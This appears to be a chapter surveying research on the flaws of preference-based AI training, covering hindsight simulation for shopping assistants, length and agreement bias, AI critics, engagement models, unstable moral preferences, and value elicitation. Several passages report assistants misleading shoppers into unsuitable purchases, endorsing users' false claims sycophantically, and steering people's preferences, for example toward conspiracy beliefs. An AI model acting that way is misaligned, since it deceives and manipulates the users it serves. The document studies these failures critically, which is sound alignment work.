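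Llama 3.1 70B played the judge as well as simulating the outcomes, so no human labels went into training. Liang and colleagues scored the real value of the advice separately. Buying nothing was worth 0 and an unsuitable product −1. A suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,200 when $900 would have been enough scored 0.75. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

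| Training feedback | Satisfaction | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable, though they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time.

Liang and colleagues trained assistants from Llama 3 8B in these two ways, then had 200 people use them. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return what they had bought.

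| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, so more ratings of that kind would not have shown which one was misleading them. The human study was limited, however, to ten shopping scenarios and prewritten replies.

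### What the simulation has to get right

Hindsight simulation works only if the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome by what it says. Developers can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator will still make mistakes, but the assistant can't cause them by exaggerating.

Occasional random mistakes by the simulator do limited damage because, like the labels that Wu reversed at random, they shrink the apparent difference between good and bad advice without changing which looks better. Consistent mistakes are more serious. If the simulator treats every television of one brand as 8K, the assistant will learn to recommend that brand.

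The shopping test made accurate simulation easy because the product details contained the answer. This may be why the assistant's own, much smaller model did nearly as well as the 70B model (the gap between 0.12 and 0.18 could be chance). In the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied, a simulator would have to predict how a friend would react to never getting an apology, with no table of facts to consult.

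The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in the difference between two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof concerns accurate hindsight, so a long simulation full of mistakes gets no such guarantee. Liang and colleagues accept that advice with complicated long-term effects will need more adaptive simulations.

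### Correcting the score for length or agreement

Statistical correction changes the score without changing the labels. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words, regardless of content. Subtracting that bonus lowers a 300-word answer from 2.0 to 1.4 and a 100-word answer from 1.8 to 1.6, so the shorter answer should rank higher.

Correcting for length can remove the reward for padding. The correction in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* held Qwen3-8B's average answer at 1,178 tokens and still raised its score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so RLHF's gains don't have to come from longer answers. But the correction doesn't make a confident false claim about a television any less attractive.

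Some extra length is also useful. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where annotators preferred a longer answer, whether or not they had good use for it, their failure rate more than doubled. The paper argues more broadly that correcting one bias redirects the pressure of training towards others.

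Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for agreement, which subtracts a penalty from replies that endorse a user's false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

τ × log(average of exp(score/τ) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with heavy training, it comes to 0.86 points. The penalty would leave any sycophancy that the model had before training. It also requires a way to detect false claims, which is what the raters lacked in the first place, and lowering β for labels that an AI judge considers biased has much the same limitation. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty, although they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

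### Expert raters and AI critics

Experts can correct mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge. An expert on televisions would know that the first model isn't 8K, no matter how confidently the reply says it is. But experts can't foresee every consequence, and they may overlook problems that nobody asked them to look for. OpenAI's testers worried more about GPT-4o's tone and style than about sycophancy, and the company then gave more weight to ordinary users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

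AI critics are a cheaper way to give raters information they lack. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used various kinds of AI assistance to check whether statements were factually correct. When they saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the statements the AI got wrong. Showing them only search results, or a debate between AI arguments for and against the statement, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored this material.

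*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which AI critiques of scientific papers covered a broad range of evidence but also influenced which problems the human supervisors paid attention to. An error the critic misses may therefore become harder for people to find.

When all raters see the same critique, its mistakes don't average out. Suppose unaided raters correctly judge a claim 70% of the time, and a critic is right 80% of the time. If raters always follow the critic, each becomes more accurate, but a panel of any size is still right only 80% of the time. If unaided raters err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three raters and 92% with eleven. That advantage disappears if the same confident tone misleads all the unaided raters. Developers could keep some of the critic's accuracy and some of the raters' independence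 by recording each rater's own verdict before showing the critique.

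## Preferences that conflict or change over time

A guest at a party has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away. The host can't tell which, even after watching every choice the guest made. An expert or an AI critic would not help, because the guest isn't mistaken about the chips.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people who scroll through posts or videos. In the model, each person has an impulsive self, which wants one more item whenever the last one caught its attention, and a deliberate self, which knows when it has had enough.

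### More use and less welfare

With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Its interest survives each item with probability q, and once the interest has gone, further items are worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. On average,

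items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the deliberate self wants, and the second covers those the person views after the point when the deliberate self would have preferred to leave. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit the platform, and stays away if it expects negative welfare.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table compares two ways of changing the content.

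| Content | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from 10 items to 14, but one cuts welfare to 1 and the other raises it to 7. A platform that only measures the length of visits cannot tell the two changes apart. If it keeps raising p, visits grow to 15 items and welfare falls to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

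Content that is hard to stop viewing isn't always harmful. If it is also more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + 0.4p, welfare rises to 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls.

The platform in this model tries to maximise welfare and goes wrong only because it assumes that people stay for as long as they want to. A developer who counted long conversations with an assistant as successes would make the same assumption. The model itself relies on the judgment that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. It also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out, and those who don't may never quit.

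### The same moral question on different days

People may also give different answers on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. The analysis covered 19 participants in one study and 52 in another, after excluding people who answered fewer than half of the questions.

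In the larger study, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three repeated questions with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three harder ones. These figures overstate people's consistency, since someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would match their own more frequent choice about 59% of the time. By a rough calculation, two answers from the same person to the same hard question would agree about 80% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

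Carelessness probably explains little of this. The researchers had dropped sessions in which people failed an attention check. They also asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, as the drift-diffusion model would predict for close decisions. On one question, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

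To test whether people changed their answers because the choices were close, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and compared the two patients' weighted totals. The closer the totals were, the more often people changed their answers to the hard questions. Part of this relationship comes from the method, because the repeated answers helped determine the weights, so someone who wavers between two patients will seem to value them about equally.

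Keswani, Cousins and colleagues avoid the problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), by leaving the repeated questions out when they estimate the weights. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Participants chose differently from usual between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and they still did so more often when the patients were closely matched. The people who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the true rates could be higher.

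Neither study involved doctors or patients, and the decisions about who should get a kidney were hypothetical. People may answer more consistently when the decision is real, or when they have had years to think about it.

### Learning, tiredness or chance

People can change their answers without changing their views. For example, someone who consistently finds two patients almost equally deserving may pick different ones on different days.

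To look for changes in how people made decisions, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of predictions. Models fitted to simulated answers from one unchanging rule agreed on about 89%, and the researchers take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulation did not include wavering over close calls, which would also make a person with fixed priorities answer differently between sessions.

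They were surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often, at 73%. However, these models used all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data as the single-session models. The small difference therefore understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. In their study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. If people were only wavering at random, neighbouring sessions would differ as much as distant ones. Philip Converse used the same reasoning to identify non-attitudes in political surveys. The trend was weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12.

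Participants also changed in different ways. Those with stable answers gradually relied on fewer features, while the 153 participants with the least stable answers kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. AI models trained to predict an individual's choices were wrong more often for this group than for the most stable one, by 16 percentage points with one common method. For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with the time since training.

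Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that result from reflection, and ignore changes caused by fatigue, distraction or bias. For example, a participant might take a patient's past drinking into account in the first session and ignore it by the fifth. They may have concluded that drinking shouldn't matter, or they may have been saving effort by looking at fewer features. The developer should give the later answers more weight in the first case and the earlier answers more weight in the second. Because the choices are the same in both cases, the researchers call for data on people's reasons. They do not offer a working procedure or say who would carry one out.

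When a participant gives conflicting answers at different times, a developer could show them both answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone who has stopped considering a feature to save effort might recognise this when asked. But people are bad at identifying the causes of their own choices, as the choice blindness experiments showed, and they may defend whichever answer is more recent.

A developer could instead test for fatigue by repeating the questions after a long break. If the participant then takes drinking into account again, tiredness is the likelier explanation. The test can identify what caused a preference to change, but someone must still decide which causes are acceptable. In kidney allocation, the patients also have a stake in that decision. Boerstler and colleagues point out that patients care which of them is chosen even if the person choosing is indifferent.

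### Preferences that the AI changes

An AI could cause changes in people's preferences as well as observe them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could obey either request. If its developer trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with the fast food.

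In a simpler example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob values each recommendation at −100 before his conversion and at +100 afterwards. Suppose doing nothing has a value of 0 and the system recommends conspiracy theories three times in a row.

| Whose judgment counts | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
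| Bob at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him from sceptic to believer, since the later gains outweigh the first loss. Conversion looks even better if the system judges by his final preferences. Using his initial preferences seems safer only because he started out as a sceptic. If he had been a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the same rule would require the system to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts.

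Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead them to a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves this ambition will persuade him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however much he comes to dislike it.

The figures in the table don't determine whether to go by Bob's earlier or later preferences. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob dislikes at first and comes to love, every figure would stay the same, but many people would favor his later preferences. Choosing a reference time therefore means deciding which kinds of change are good for him.

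Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Besides the three in the table, they consider these:

| What the AI should serve | Problem |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on them, and it would still push Derek into poetry |
| Current preferences, without altering how they develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
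| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | The AI may choose clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may favour doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Developers who never consider which of a person's changing preferences to serve still make that choice by default. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to serving final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. A reply that wins them over through flattery therefore gets a higher rating.

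The argument relies on invented examples, so it can't show how often assistants change what people want. But the examples assume that the developer knows exactly what the person wants at every moment, including what they would want under other circumstances. Even with that knowledge, no objective works in every case, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem.

### Asking which values are wiser

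Developers could look for something more stable than individual choices, such as the values behind them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people usually describe their values with words like "freedom" or with political slogans, which give an assistant little guidance. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about as ends in themselves.

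The researchers tested a method for collecting such values with 500 people selected to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three contentious requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One person's card might direct attention to whether the girl can decide without pressure, and another's to whether she has someone older and wiser to talk to.

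To compare the cards, participants then read stories by GPT-4 about people who used to follow one value and now followed another, and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. If participants judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A, then D gains from the support for A, even if nobody has compared D with B. In an ordinary vote, people would support only the values they already held, and the most common would win. The researchers found that some top-ranked values came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion.

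Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. These answers show that people accepted the method, which matters if a company wants to claim public support. They are weaker evidence that the method found people's considered values, since someone can be pleased with a well-written summary that slightly changes what they meant.

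When participants chose values that would be wise to apply to a request, they selected cards written for that request 38.2% of the time and cards written for other requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations. But if a card about disciplining a child suits a question about abortion equally well, the cards may be less specific than the researchers intended. They also left training a model on the graph to future work, so the trial did not test whether the graph would lead to better replies.

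### Letting people deliberate

People might also reach more considered views by talking to each other. Political scientists have studied this through deliberative polls, in which a representative group reads balanced material, discusses it and answers the same questions before and after. In 2019 the organisers of one such poll, America in One Room, gathered about 500 American voters for a weekend and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. The participants changed their views more than the control group did, and often became less polarised. The comparison makes it likely that the event caused these changes, but it can't show whether the new views were better.

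In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules with the broadest support. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. However, participants voted without discussing the proposals, so the project was closer to a poll than to a deliberation. Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that some of the rules were too vague to guide a model, such as the rule that the AI should be fun.

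Discussion takes time and a moderator, and AI could reduce the need for both. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which small groups in the UK wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. People may have understood each other better, or the model may have found wording that each side could interpret in its own way.

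In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to contested requests. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some of the places where the two differed. As in Anthropic's project, participants gave their views without debating them, and the company decided which changes to accept.

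### Judging the assistant by its role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, however carefully developers collect them. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes have no settled way to weigh one value against another. Preferences work well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where most people can say how much comfort they would give up to save time. But preferences change over months or years and may conflict from one situation to the next.

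One possible remedy is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more or had thought harder. Tan and colleagues accept that this helps when someone lacks information. If Alice asked for fast food because she wrongly believed that her illness had passed, the assistant could act on what she would want if she knew the truth. But her values may have changed, so that she now cares more about enjoying her meals than about living longer. In that case her earlier and present selves are equally well informed, and the remedy gives no basis for choosing between them.

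They propose that developers judge an AI system by the standards of its role, as we judge a doctor or a teacher. A good general assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask whether she has changed her mind and then respect her answer. A clinic's assistant following a treatment plan she had agreed to might refuse her new request. In either case, the assistant can decide what to do without settling whether Alice's earlier or current preference is the real one. People would negotiate the standards, which would differ between systems.

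This would change the annotator's task less than it might seem. Tan and colleagues observe that most RLHF labels already record how good a reply is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. They consider it a mistake to treat these labels as a record of what people want overall. A developer who adopted their proposal would write the standard down and ask annotators which reply meets it better.

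Tan and colleagues offer their philosophical argument as a research agenda rather than a decisive case. Part of the problem also recurs among the people who negotiate the standard for Alice's assistant. Their preferences may also conflict or change, and the AI systems they already use may have influenced them. Documents such as the Model Spec resemble role-based standards, but a company that writes its own and consults the public afterwards falls well short of the agreement that Tan and colleagues have in mind.

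### Who prompts the reflection

The values people express after reflection also depend on how they are asked, because interviews, briefing papers and moderators all influence what people think about. More thought does not always lead to a better judgment, as the strawberry jam experiment showed.

The moral graph is especially exposed to this problem, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the language model can affect it. They instructed GPT-4 to write stories that made moving from one value to another seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Suppose 45% of participants would call a certain move wise without a story, and the story persuades another 10%. The move then has majority support and is added to the graph as an arrow. The graph had just one small cycle, which the researchers cite as a sign that people's judgments were coherent. But if GPT-4 mostly wrote stories that led towards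 values that fit its bias, some of that coherence could come from the model rather than the participants.

Ordinary preference labels aren't neutral either, since the wording of the question and the other reply on the screen influence them. In an interview, people can at least notice the influence and object, as participants could by editing their cards. The stories protected them less, because each one supported a move in only one direction. Researchers could check how much this mattered by writing a second story for each pair of values, in which the person moves the other way, and showing the two versions to different participants. If most participants in both groups approved of the move they read about, the arrow would reflect the story they had read.
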